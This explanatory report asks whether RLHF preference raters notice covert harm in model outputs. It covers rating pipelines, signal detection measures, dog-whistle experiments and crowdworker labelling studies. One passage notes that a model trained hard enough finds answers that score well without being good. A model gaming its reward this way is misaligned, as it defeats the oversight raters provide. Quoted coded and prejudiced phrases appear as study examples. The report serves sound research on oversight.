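# Can human preference raters notice covert harm in the model outputs they grade?

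## What do preference raters do, and what counts as covert harm?

A preference rater is a person, usually paid, who compares or scores a language model's answers so that a developer can train the model to give answers people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they define, such as tone, clarity and tact. It also means that a model learns what counts as harmful partly from what raters object to. Covert harm, unlike a slur, does not show in the literal wording of an answer. Few researchers have tested whether working preference raters notice it, and most of the evidence comes from related groups, such as voters who read political messages and people hired to label social media posts.

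### From one rating to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that her father's blood pressure tablets make him dizzy and asks what he should do. The model produces two answers. The first is a short recommendation that he ring his doctor before changing anything, because a different dose or drug may help. The second is longer and warmer. It offers sympathy, explains how the tablets work, gives tips on standing up slowly, and suggests along the way that he skip the tablets on days when he feels well. A rater who has never met the user reads both and says which is better.

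Rating forms vary. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) saw two answers side by side and chose on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Developers commonly discard the degree of preference and keep only which answer the rater preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs.

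A single choice teaches a model very little, so OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings for some 33,000 prompts. It used these to train a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single score. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one, and after enough pairs the reward model can score answers that no person has read. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained hard enough to raise its scores will find answers that score well without being good. Raters take no part in this last stage, so their views on harm can reach the language model only through the scores.

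If the rater in the example picked the warmer answer, the data don't record why, so the choice counts in favor of the advice about skipping tablets as well as the sympathy. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, as the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative shown.

Raters' choices are also noisy. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the procedure is based on the assumption that raters have a preference and that the task captures it. They note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who looks for emotional support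 has a good reason to choose the warm answer about the tablets.

RLHF is now one of several stages after a model's initial training, and AI systems supply part of the feedback that people once gave. Nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly how much still comes from people. According to Lambert, those companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so what human raters miss still matters.

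### Three kinds of covert harm

Covert harm is harm that the literal wording of an output does not show. There are at least three kinds, and each requires something different from a rater.

Coded language is the best-studied kind of covert harm. A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hostile, meaning for some. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people read as worldly and some read as Jewish. Suppose a user asks for a campaign speech about a factory closure, and the model writes that a cosmopolitan elite with no loyalty to any place sold the town out. People who don't know the second meaning (the out-group) hear a complaint about wealthy, well-travelled people, while those who know it (the in-group) hear an old accusation against Jews. A list of banned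 words would not help the rater much, because the same word is innocent in a travel guide. The rater has to know the second meaning and judge whether the sentence uses it.

A model can imply a stereotype without using coded language. Suppose a user asks for interview questions for two equally qualified applicants, Jamal and Connor. The model suggests asking Jamal how he makes sure he gets to work on time, and asking Connor where he wants to be in ten years. Each question is ordinary, but the difference between them is insulting, and a rater who saw only Jamal's list might find nothing wrong with it. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content from language models, makes a similar distinction between explicit abuse and implicit hostility, which relies on euphemism, sarcasm, metaphor and the reader's background knowledge.

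The advice about the tablets is a harmful part of an otherwise helpful answer. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a man can't judge from how he feels whether he needs his tablet that day. The advice isn't hostile and doesn't insult any group. To notice the harm, the rater needs to know this medical fact and think of using it while reading a kind, well-organised answer.

Sometimes the harm depends on who is asking. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes tests of language models in simulated conversations with users who showed signs of psychosis. When users only hinted at their delusions or plans, the models scored higher for enabling harm (0.82 on average, against 0.56 when users were explicit) and offered roughly half as many safety interventions. The experiment involved no preference raters, but a rater reading such a conversation would have only the same vague hints,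 and one who missed them could mistake a dangerous answer for a supportive one.

### Measuring covert harm in model-written conversations

The three kinds are easy to illustrate but hard to count. Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) made one of the more careful attempts in *They are uncultured*. They gave eight language models the opening of a conversation between two colleagues about a job applicant, and the models wrote the rest. The opening made clear that the colleagues were White and the applicant Black, or that the colleagues were Brahmin and the applicant Dalit (castes at the top and bottom of the Indian hierarchy), but it did not ask for anything hostile. The study covered four occupations, with 30 conversations for each combination of model, occupation and pair of groups, for a total of 1,920 conversations.

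The researchers drew their definitions from social psychology, mainly from theories of what makes people feel threatened as members of a group, and arrived at seven measures.

| Measure | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| Categorization threat | The colleagues stereotype or judge the applicant by group |
| Morality threat | They treat the group as immoral or rule-breaking |
| Competence threat | They treat the group as incapable |
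| Realistic threat | They treat the group as a danger to their own safety, prosperity or resources |
| Symbolic threat | They treat the group as a danger to their own values or standards |
| Disparagement | They rank the applicant's group below their own |
| Opportunity harm | The applicant's chance of the job shrinks because of the group |

Three expert raters then labelled 100 of the conversations on a four-point scale for each measure. They were members of the research team and, between them, had lived experience of caste in India and race in the United States. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.717, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All three gave the same label 63% of the time. A majority settled most of the remaining cases, and discussion settled those where all three differed.

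The language model GPT-4-Turbo labelled the full set. The team tried 31 versions of its instructions, reduced the scale to yes or no, and kept the version that produced labels closest to the experts'. The model agreed with the experts in 76% of cases for disparagement and 93% for categorization threat, with the other measures in between. These figures are probably a little too high, because the team used the same 100 conversations to choose the instructions and to test them.

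At least one of the seven harms appeared in 69% of the caste conversations and 48% of the race conversations. Perspective API, a widely used automatic toxicity detector, mostly gave scores below 0.3, the level at which its makers recommend a human check. GPT-4-Turbo wrote almost nothing harmful, though it also judged the conversations. The models are several years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the method and the detector's failure are of more lasting interest.

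In much of this material, "covert" means free of swearing and slurs, which is enough to get past a toxicity detector but surely not past most people. One colleague worries that a Black applicant "might have trouble communicating" with a mostly White team, which is a fair example of a politely worded stereotype. But another says of Dalits, "They are not reliable," which anyone can recognize as prejudice without training.

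The study also did not test preference raters or crowdworkers, who are recruited through online platforms for short tasks. Dammu and colleagues avoided crowdworkers, citing doubts about their reliability, their habit of using language models to do the work, and the distress that the material might cause. The agreement of 0.717 was therefore among people who had helped to write the definitions and knew what they were looking for. Raters told only to pick the better answer would probably agree less.

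### Noticing, judging and marking down

To penalize a harmful answer, a rater has to notice the harm, judge that it makes the answer bad, and then mark the answer down. A rater can fail at any of these steps. In the campaign speech example, a rater who doesn't know the code won't notice the second meaning of "cosmopolitan". Another may notice it but think it harmless or agree with it. A third may notice and dislike it but still rank the speech first because the other speech was dull.

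The instructions alone can cause that last outcome. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore correctly favour an answer in one phase and reject it in the other. Raters also filled in yes-or-no boxes for specific faults, such as "gives harmful advice" and "denigrates a protected class", but the reward model was trained on the rankings. The team had earlier asked raters more generally whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the output.

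Psychologists who study bystanders divide the process into similar steps. *The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice* describes the Confronting Prejudiced Responses model, in which a bystander must recognise prejudice, see it as urgent, accept responsibility for acting and find a suitable response. The last step is easier for a rater because the form supplies the response.

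When people say they didn't notice anything, that is poor evidence that they noticed nothing. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked people online to judge which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on one trial added an unexpected red line. About 29% said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual, yet 64% of these people correctly guessed which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Later experiments included trials with no added line and found that people leaned towards answering "no" whether or not a line had appeared. The results show that people as a group picked up more than they reported, but they are only an analogy here, because spotting a line shown for a fifth of a second is very different from reading a speech.

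### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1940s and 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens. It separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. In this theory, a rater gathers evidence that an answer is harmful and flags the answer if the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the rater tells harmful answers from harmless ones, and the criterion is the threshold for flagging.

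Both come from two numbers. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the rater flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the rater flags. The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

where d′ (pronounced "dee-prime") is sensitivity and c is the criterion. A d′ of zero means that the rater cannot tell the two sorts of item apart at all. A positive c means a rater who is slow to flag.

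Suppose rater A flags 40% of covertly harmful items and 5% of harmless ones. The z values are −0.253 and −1.645, so d′ is about 1.39 and c is about 0.95. Rater B flags 70% of the harmful items and 20% of the harmless ones. The z values are 0.524 and −0.842, so d′ is about 1.37 and c is about 0.16. B catches far more of the harm because B flags more readily, not because B is better at recognising it.

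A and B now each grade 1,000 answers, of which 100 are covertly harmful. A catches 40 and wrongly flags 45 harmless ones. B catches 70 and wrongly flags 180. A's accuracy is 89.5% and B's is 79%, but a rater who flagged nothing would score 90%. When harm is rare, accuracy is therefore close to useless for measuring who notices it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found the same problem in language models deciding when to call a software tool. Even after the researchers gave equal weight to cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't, two models had almost the same accuracy. Yet one hardly ever called the tool, and the other called it most of the time.

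Which rater is preferable depends on what the errors cost. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which applies signal detection to people who label bullying posts for a large technology company, includes a formula for working backwards from a labeller's behaviour to the costs that would justify it:

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = ((1 − p) / p) × exp(−t·d′ + d′² / 2)

Here p is the share of items that are harmful, and t is the rater's threshold, equal to z(1 − false alarm rate). If one answer in ten is harmful, rater A behaves as though missing a harmful answer were about 2.4 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Rater B behaves as though it were about 7 times as bad. A developer who thinks a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm would want B's threshold, and could perhaps get A to adopt it by changing the instructions or incentives. Improving sensitivity, by contrast, may require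 knowledge that neither rater has.

The arithmetic has limits that matter particularly for covert harm. It counts hits against a reference label, the label that a study treats as correct, so a rater who notices the coded meaning but doesn't judge it harmful produces the same miss as a rater who never noticed it. A low d′ also doesn't show whether the items were hard or the labeller was rushing, as *Fairness On The Ground* acknowledges, and the simple model fits badly when many items are truly ambiguous. In small samples, a rater may catch none of, say, five harmful items, which gives a hit rate of zero and an infinite z-score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the usual correction of adding one half to each count.

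Ordinary preference data do not contain hits and false alarms. The rater who chose the warmer answer about the tablets said only that it was better than the other one, which leaves open whether the rater thought it was harmless. To measure that rater's sensitivity or criterion, a researcher has to ask separately about harm, and asking may make the rater examine the answers more closely than usual.

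## Which audiences notice coded political appeals?

Political scientists were studying who notices coded messages well before companies trained chatbots on human ratings. Their participants are voters and members of survey panels, who read or watch a message and then give an opinion of the speaker or a policy, rather than grade a model's answers. Unlike ordinary preference data, the better experiments include a comparison group that gets the same message without the code, so researchers can see what difference the code made.

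### A hymn in a campaign speech

In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and idealism of the American people. To most listeners this was "fluffy political boilerplate", as Saul (2016) puts it in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language*. But many fundamentalist Christians know the phrase from the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood", where it refers to the power of Christ. Bush needed votes both from them and from people whom fundamentalism made nervous.

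The political scientist Bethany Albertson tested the line in an experiment. Participants watched a video of an invented candidate for Congress, Mike Reynolds, who praised Americans for visiting prisoners, sheltering battered women and keeping lonely old people company. Only the last sentence varied. In the coded version Reynolds used Bush's phrase, in the openly religious version he made the religious content obvious, and in the control version he said nothing religious. Albertson cut the word "faith", which Bush had used in the same sentence, because it would have given even the control version a religious meaning. Participants then rated their impression of Reynolds from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) and how likely they would be to vote for him, also on a five-point scale.

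The design only works if one group knows the phrase and the other doesn't, so Albertson checked. Callers pretending to work on a school project about hymns rang ten Pentecostal churches. Five agreed to take part, and all five knew the hymn. Their answers about two other hymns varied, which suggests they weren't simply saying yes to everything. Most participants in the experiment who said they had heard the phrase before said it came from church or a hymn, and they did not mention Bush.

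Albertson ran the experiment on 402 Pentecostals in May 2006 and on a general sample of 783 people. The main comparison is between Pentecostals who knew the phrase and people in the general sample who did not.

| Version of the speech | Impression, Pentecostals | Impression, general sample | Vote, Pentecostals | Vote, general sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 3.94 | 3.61 | 3.51 | 3.21 |
| Openly religious | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.03 |
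| Control | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.27 | 3.35 |

The coded phrase raised the Pentecostals' impression of Reynolds by almost half a point over the control. In the general sample it made almost no difference, while an openly religious appeal lowered his rating by about a fifth of a point. That drop depended on whether people already thought politicians talked too much about faith, clearly for voting intention and less clearly for first impressions. If those people had recognized the hymn in the coded version, some of them would presumably have rated Reynolds lower for it too.

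That is good but indirect evidence that the general audience missed the code. Nobody asked these participants what they thought the phrase meant, and a person who recognises a hymn and doesn't mind it may give the same rating as a person who doesn't recognise it. The voting figures also support the conclusion slightly less clearly than the impressions do. In the general sample, the coded version scored 0.14 below the control, and the openly religious version scored 0.32 below. The 0.14 gap may be noise, but I would not treat the result as proof that nobody noticed the code.

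When Albertson added back the Pentecostals who did not know the phrase, its effect on impressions weakened and its effect on voting, which had been borderline, was no longer statistically significant. Knowing the phrase therefore seems to matter more than being Pentecostal. The Pentecostals who knew it also preferred the coded appeal to an openly religious one, although 85% of all the Pentecostals thought political leaders expressed too little faith. This may be because, as Saul suggests, fundamentalists hear religious content in the phrase and also take it as a sign that the speaker talks as they do and is one of them.

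### Asking people what a word means

To learn more directly what people hear, researchers at the University of Gothenburg gave Swedish respondents sentences that each contained a suspected dog whistle and asked them to replace it with their own words. *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT* (Hertzberg, Sayeed and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The Swedish unions are controlled by globalists". A respondent who replaces "globalists" with "people concerned with international affairs" has taken the word at face value, while one who writes "communists" or an anti-Semitic slur has heard another meaning.

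The full survey, conducted in February and March 2021, tested twelve expressions from Swedish political messaging. It sampled 1,780 volunteers from a survey panel, balanced to match the population in age, gender and education. *Can political dogwhistles be predicted by distributional methods* (Boholm, Rönnerstrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the number who completed the task as 1,045, while *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 900. The figure of 900 fits the 51% participation rate that both papers give. Coders then sorted each replacement by whether it matched the coded meaning, the literal meaning, or neither.

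Hertzberg and colleagues published counts for five of the expressions.

| Expression, in translation | Unique responses | Responses with the coded meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remigration | 776 | 268 | 35% |
| Refugee policy | 801 | 216 | 27% |
| Suburban gang | 816 | 172 | 21% |
| Help on location | 788 | 108 | 14% |
| Enrich | 813 | 102 | 13% |

As code, "suburban gang" means a gang of immigrants and "remigration" means deportation. "Enrich" is sarcastic, so people who say that immigrants enrich Sweden may mean that immigrants commit crimes there. For each of the five expressions, most responses did not include the coded meaning.

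These shares count unique responses, so they may not match the share of people who heard the code. They also depend on the instructions, which the papers describe differently. According to Hertzberg and colleagues, respondents had to write what the expression "really" meant, which hints fairly strongly that it meant something else. According to the 2024 paper, they had to keep the meaning of the sentence largely the same, which is more neutral. A hint would inflate the counts, but some people who heard an insult to immigrants may not have wanted to type one, which would lower them.

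Even the coders sometimes found the task difficult. They were Swedish speakers who knew the country's politics and worked from written guidelines. They agreed perfectly about "suburban gang", but for "remigration" their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.74 in the first round and 0.55 in the second. The literal and coded meanings of "remigration" differ mainly in whether the migrants leave by choice, and a short replacement for the word may not make that clear.

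Hertzberg and colleagues do not break down their counts by respondents' politics, so the counts alone can't show which voters recognized the codes. Exposure plausibly plays a part. "Globalist", for example, is almost twenty times as common on Flashback, a Swedish forum with a strong anti-immigrant current, as on the family forum Familjeliv, and shifts towards coded use tend to appear on Flashback first. But people can also learn a code from opponents, and someone who reads Flashback to argue with its users may know the vocabulary as well as anyone.

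### Codes that work on people who don't notice them

So far the in-group has been the people who understand the code. Saul argues that some dog whistles have a different kind of target. With an overt dog whistle, such as Bush's hymn, the intended audience recognises the second message. A covert dog whistle influences people who are not aware of it at all, and it stops working properly once they become aware. (Saul's 2016 draft calls the two types "explicit" and "implicit". "Covert" is also narrower here than in "covert harm", which includes both types.)

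The best-known example is a television advertisement from the 1988 presidential campaign that attacked Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate, over a scheme that gave prisoners temporary leave. It told the story of Willie Horton, who had raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave. The narration did not mention race, but the picture showed that Horton was Black. Saul takes her explanation from the political scientist Tali Mendelberg. By the late twentieth century, most White Americans rejected openly racist appeals and did not want to think of themselves as racist. Many still held beliefs that psychologists call racial resentment, which surveys measure with statements such as "It's really a matter of some people not trying hard enough". The advertisement could make that resentment influence a vote without making the voter think about race.

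Survey data from the campaign fit this account. Racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Dukakis's opponent, George H. W. Bush, the more they saw of the advertisement, and this link began to weaken after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Dukakis's poll numbers also fell and then recovered, though Saul rightly notes that the polls alone don't prove the advertisement was responsible.

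An experiment by Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley, which Saul also describes, better isolates the effect of coded language. They asked people whether they would rather spend money on new prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. For half the participants, the wording was "violent inner city criminals". People's racial attitudes were related to their answers only when the question included "inner city". In that version, people who held negative stereotypes of Black Americans and thought the justice system fair leaned towards prisons, and people with the opposite views leaned away from prisons.

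This shows that the phrase had an effect, but not whether participants noticed its coded meaning. Saul concedes that racially liberal participants may have consciously recognised "inner city" as a euphemism and reacted against it. If so, the same phrase could be a covert dog whistle to some readers and obvious to others.

The distinction matters when choosing people to look for coded language. Someone from the in-group can explain an overt dog whistle, as a Pentecostal could explain the hymn. A covert dog whistle works only while its target audience doesn't notice it, so those people can't explain it.

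### Recognising hostility without objecting to it

If Mendelberg is right, coded racial appeals should work and open ones should fail. Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer tested this in 2019 on more than 800 White Americans. According to an account published by Brown University, they first measured each participant's racial resentment. About two weeks later, each participant read one of three short statements without being told who made it. The coded statement, by Ronald Reagan, was about welfare, "inner cities" and absent fathers. The openly racist statement, by the American Freedom Party, was about food stamps. The control was a senator's complaint about "global warming alarmists". Participants then gave their views on welfare.

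The coded statement strengthened the link between resentment and opposition to welfare, but mainly among White liberals with high resentment. The openly racist statement also turned these liberals against welfare, but less strongly. Conservatives' views of welfare did not change after reading either racial statement, though they had less support for welfare to lose. Wetts called the results surprising and said many people would have expected conservatives to respond more.

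An effect found in an unexpected subgroup deserves some suspicion. The researchers estimated that racially resentful liberals make up about 3% of the population, so the key comparison probably rests on a small part of the sample. The control is also a weak match, because Reagan's statement argued against welfare and the control group read no such argument. The second experiment helps with both problems. The researchers rewrote the statements to be about gun laws, and resentful liberals again moved in the expected direction, this time towards stricter gun control. Wetts concluded in Talking Points Memo that such messages now seem most effective with White liberals whose resentment is above average. That conclusion is about who changes their mind, which people may do whether or not they notice the code.

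Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek, in *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric*, cast doubt on the contrast between coded and open appeals. They ran four nationally representative survey experiments after other researchers had failed to replicate the older results. Racial attitudes had a large and stable influence on political judgements whether the message was coded or open. Many participants recognised the hostile content of a message but were no longer angered or disturbed by it.

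Valentino and colleagues found people who saw the racism in a political appeal and did not object, contrary to the older theory that people reject racism once they recognize it. For the question of who notices, this is perhaps the most important result in the political research. Anspach (2021), in *Trumping the Equality Norm*, likewise concludes that the norm of racial equality weakened during Donald Trump's time in politics. The explanation is still disputed. *The "Racist Card"*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, accepts that recent tests of the older theory have failed but questions whether weaker norms are the reason. Its title suggests that accusations of racism are losing their political power.

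Coded phrases also stop being covert as more people learn what they mean. An article in The Conversation argues that Americans now broadly understand what Trump means by "law and order" and "the suburbs", so these phrases are no longer dog whistles. It argues that still calling them dog whistles suggests that Trump's supporters don't notice the appeal, when they may be ignoring or endorsing it.

Talk of bias against Christians is a newer code, and people can draw the racial inference from it and still find the message acceptable. *White by Another Name?* reports four experiments with 4,307 Christian adults in the United States. Reading about bias against Christians led White Christians, but not Black Christians, to perceive more bias against White people. In another experiment, White Christians thought that a politician who worried about anti-Christian bias cared more about anti-White bias,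 and was more willing to fight for White people, than a politician in a control condition. Yet Wilkins and Al-Kire, two of the researchers, report that both Black and White Christians found the message about Christians less offensive than an open message about anti-White bias, whether they thought the politician was conservative or liberal.

The group a code insults does not always respond to it most strongly. In *When Race Matters and When It Doesn't* (2007), only oblique references to race activated resentment among White participants. Among Black participants, explicit references most reliably brought race into their thinking about an issue, and the effect of oblique ones depended on whether they called up negative images of Black people. However, the experiment measured how people thought about political issues, and a Black participant could have recognised an oblique reference without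 changing position on any issue.

### Are researchers reading codes into innocent speech?

A sceptic could say that much of this research finds codes because researchers go looking for them. People may talk about inner cities because they are interested in cities, and a politician who wants to cut public spending has to mention it. Quaranto observes in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* that critics often infer a racist intention from the mere use of a phrase like "law and order", while the accused usually deny it. Critics have also called one public figure's silence and another's clothes dog whistles.

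Saul's examples show how broadly the term "dog whistle" can be applied. She describes an experiment in which Nicholas Valentino and colleagues showed people versions of an advertisement for George W. Bush with the same words and different pictures. Racial resentment had more influence on people's choice of candidate after they heard the words about "wasteful spending", even when the pictures were of medical files and the Statue of Liberty. Saul concludes that "government spending" has become a racial dog whistle. She may be right about the phrase's effect on voters, but a rule that flagged text for using it would also flag many ordinary budget debates.

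The experiments deal with this problem in different ways. Albertson's is the most convincing, because the hymn exists regardless of what the researcher thinks of Bush, the churches confirmed that they knew it, and people who knew the phrase reacted differently from people who didn't. Hurwitz and Peffley changed only two words and assigned the versions at random, so the difference in answers can't come from a researcher's interpretation of the text. The Swedish researchers chose the suspect expressions themselves but let ordinary respondents supply the meanings. If the second meanings had existed only in the researchers' heads, few respondents would have written them down. The Swedish study's weak points are the possible hint in its instructions and its reliance on coders' judgement about what counts as a coded answer.

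Wetts and Willer used real political statements, which makes the experiment more realistic but less exact. The statements differ in much more than whether they contain coded language, so a reader may respond to Reagan's argument as well as to the phrase "inner cities". The experiments on anti-Christian bias handle this problem better because participants reported what they thought the politician cared about.

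None of these designs mixes coded sentences with innocent ones that use the same words and counts both misses and false alarms, as a signal detection researcher would want. The Swedish counts come closest to a hit rate, but there is no corresponding false alarm rate. If a respondent writes "Jews" for "globalists", the survey can't show whether they are well informed about far-right language or would give the same answer for "globalists" in an article about shipping.

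Setting aside speakers' intentions resolves part of the disagreement. Quaranto argues that a phrase is covertly coded when it has two established uses, one that all competent speakers know and one that only some of them know. The speaker needn't know the second use. A research assistant who reads out a question about "inner city criminals" without knowing the study's purpose can produce the same effect as a campaign strategist. This helps raters judge a language model's output, because they can ask whether the second use exists and fits the sentence without deciding what the model meant. It doesn't settle every case, because the shared meaning is also real and is often the only one that applies.

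### From voters to preference raters

The finding that applies most easily to raters is that people must know a code to notice it. Paying raters to read carefully doesn't teach them codes they don't know, but careful reading may help them notice codes they partly know. Raters have been asked to judge the wording, while a voter watching an advertisement has no particular reason to examine it.

Comparing answers might also help raters notice coded appeals. Albertson's participants each saw only one version of the speech. A rater who sees "inner city criminals" in one answer and "criminals" in the other may wonder why the first adds "inner city". None of these experiments tested this, and pairs of model answers usually differ in so many ways that two extra words would be easy to overlook.

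Most of the political studies also measure reactions, such as a candidate's rating, a vote, or support for a policy. In *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, for instance, Bonikowski and Zhang conclude that talk against elites can activate hostility towards minorities. That finding is about attitudes and is little evidence of whether anyone recognised a code. The Swedish survey and the experiments on anti-Christian bias come closer to measuring recognition, and Valentino and colleagues report it directly, but none of these studies required participants to give a message a lower rating if they recognised it.

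For RLHF, though, reactions matter in their own right, because a preference rating is a reaction. Albertson's table resembles preference data. The people who understood the code gave the coded speech the highest score of the three, and those who didn't scored it about the same as the control. A hymn is harmless, and the result might be different for a hostile code that repels many of the people who know it. But if every rater either liked such a code or couldn't recognize it, none of them would have a reason to mark it down.

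## How well do crowdworkers and experts spot coded or implied hostility?

People who label text for research do a job much closer to a preference rater's than voters do, because they are paid to judge one item after another. Researchers have often decided in advance which items are hostile, so they can count the labellers' misses and false alarms as well as their reactions. However, most of the labelling studies use social media posts rather than model outputs, and most tell the labellers what to look for.

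### Finding a dog whistle among ordinary sentences

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of whether ordinary people notice coded language, in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*. They took 100 sentences from Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress. Fifty used a one-word dog whistle in its coded sense, 25 used a known dog whistle in its innocent sense, and 25 contained no such word. Their standard example is "soy", which normally refers to a bean but can also imply that a man is liberal and therefore weak and effeminate.

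The researchers recruited 62 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $15 an hour. The workers produced 720 annotations, or about seven per sentence. They said whether each sentence contained a dog whistle and, if so, chose the expression and its meaning from lists of seven options, including one for workers who were unsure or didn't see the answer listed.

| Question | Accuracy | F1 | Implied share of coded sentences answered correctly |
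|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dog whistle present? | 66.8% | 64.8 | 61% |
| Which expression is it? | 49.0% | 33.6 | 26% |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% | 29.7 | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy and F1 figures that Kruk and colleagues published. F1 falls when workers miss coded sentences or flag harmless ones. When asked whether coded language was present, workers were wrong 33.2% of the time. Since F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + errors), a score of 64.8 means that correctly flagged coded sentences, or hits, made up 30.6% of all annotations. If half the annotations concerned coded sentences, workers caught the coded ones 61% of the time and wrongly flagged the harmless ones about 28% of the time.

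The published accuracies for naming the expression and its meaning therefore overstate the workers' ability, because they include harmless sentences in which there was nothing to name. Workers flagged about six in ten coded sentences but found the right expression in only about a quarter of all coded sentences. More than half of the correct flags came from workers who couldn't pick out the coded expression even from a short list. They may have guessed or reacted to another provocative word. Workers who found the expression usually chose the right meaning too.

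These rates give a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about 0.16. The invented raters A and B in the earlier example both had a d′ of nearly 1.4. The workers weren't especially reluctant to flag a sentence, so their main problem was low sensitivity.

Two members of the research team with experience in the field set the reference labels. They took the dog whistles from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, labelled each sentence independently, and kept only those they agreed on. They discarded fewer than five sentences, which even specialists found ambiguous.

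The researchers vetted workers by checking their answers on the harmless sentences. Half of these contained nothing suspicious, so a careful worker should rarely have flagged them. This check catches people who flag everything, but someone who answered "no" every time would pass it. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, found that workers often marked every answer true or every answer false until the study introduced quality criteria. Removing people who flag too much also lowers the measured false alarm rate below that of an ordinary crowd.

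The participants were split almost evenly by politics, with 24 liberals and 22 conservatives, but 53 were White and only two were Black. The sample was too small for Kruk and colleagues to compare groups. They also didn't test any experts, so their results don't show how much better a specialist would do. The language models they tested did better than the workers on all three tasks.

All the workers knew to look for dog whistles, but preference raters usually don't. A person asked to choose the better of two campaign speeches is thinking about style and content, and most pairs contain no coded language. Raters from the same pool would therefore probably notice fewer dog whistles than these workers did, though this is an inference, because Kruk and colleagues did not give the same sentences to people who weren't looking. Any difference would come from people who know the code, since a warning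 doesn't help those who don't. Preference raters could still do better than these workers if a developer hires better-informed people, or if a model's full answer offers clues that one sentence does not.

### Implied hate and microaggressions

Much implied hostility contains no coded vocabulary. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) collected tweets from prominent American hate groups and filtered out those with openly offensive language. The remaining tweets included "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." A reader who understands every word still has to work out why the writer thinks it isn't a coincidence.

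Three Mechanical Turk workers sorted each tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. They had first read a definition and examples and answered all five questions on a quiz correctly. At least two of the three agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, compared with 78% expected if they had chosen labels at random. All three agreed on 45.6%, compared with 11% for random choices.

ElSherief and colleagues then set out to sort the implicit tweets into six categories of hate, such as white grievance, irony and inferiority. Mechanical Turk workers agreed less than 30% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the categories were too subtle for crowdworkers. They instead trained three research assistants, who worked through seven practice batches and discussed their disagreements after each one. The assistants' Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.61 on the next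 150 tweets and 0.55 halfway through the main task.

The low figure for crowdworkers may partly reflect disagreement over overlapping categories rather than missed harm. Two people who both recognise a tweet as hostile may disagree about whether it is a grievance or a stereotype. The assistants became "experts" by practising with the researchers' scheme, and they may not have done much better than the crowd on their first batch.

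The crowd's majority vote labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate. The assistants marked about 15% of these as not hateful, leaving 4,153. They did not recheck the 13,291 tweets that the crowd had called harmless, so the dataset does not show how often they would have thought the crowd had missed hate.

In *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019) studied microaggressions, which are remarks that express prejudice subtly and often unconsciously, such as "For a female, you've got backbone." Three annotators who knew the research on the subject sorted 200 reported microaggressions into four themes. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.46).

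The researchers assumed that untrained crowdworkers were unlikely to identify microaggressions reliably, and did not test this. Instead, they asked workers to imagine having written a forum post, showed them a reply, and asked how offensive it was on a seven-point scale. The replies included 59 remarks that people had previously reported as gender-based microaggressions, along with others that were clearly harmless or clearly offensive.

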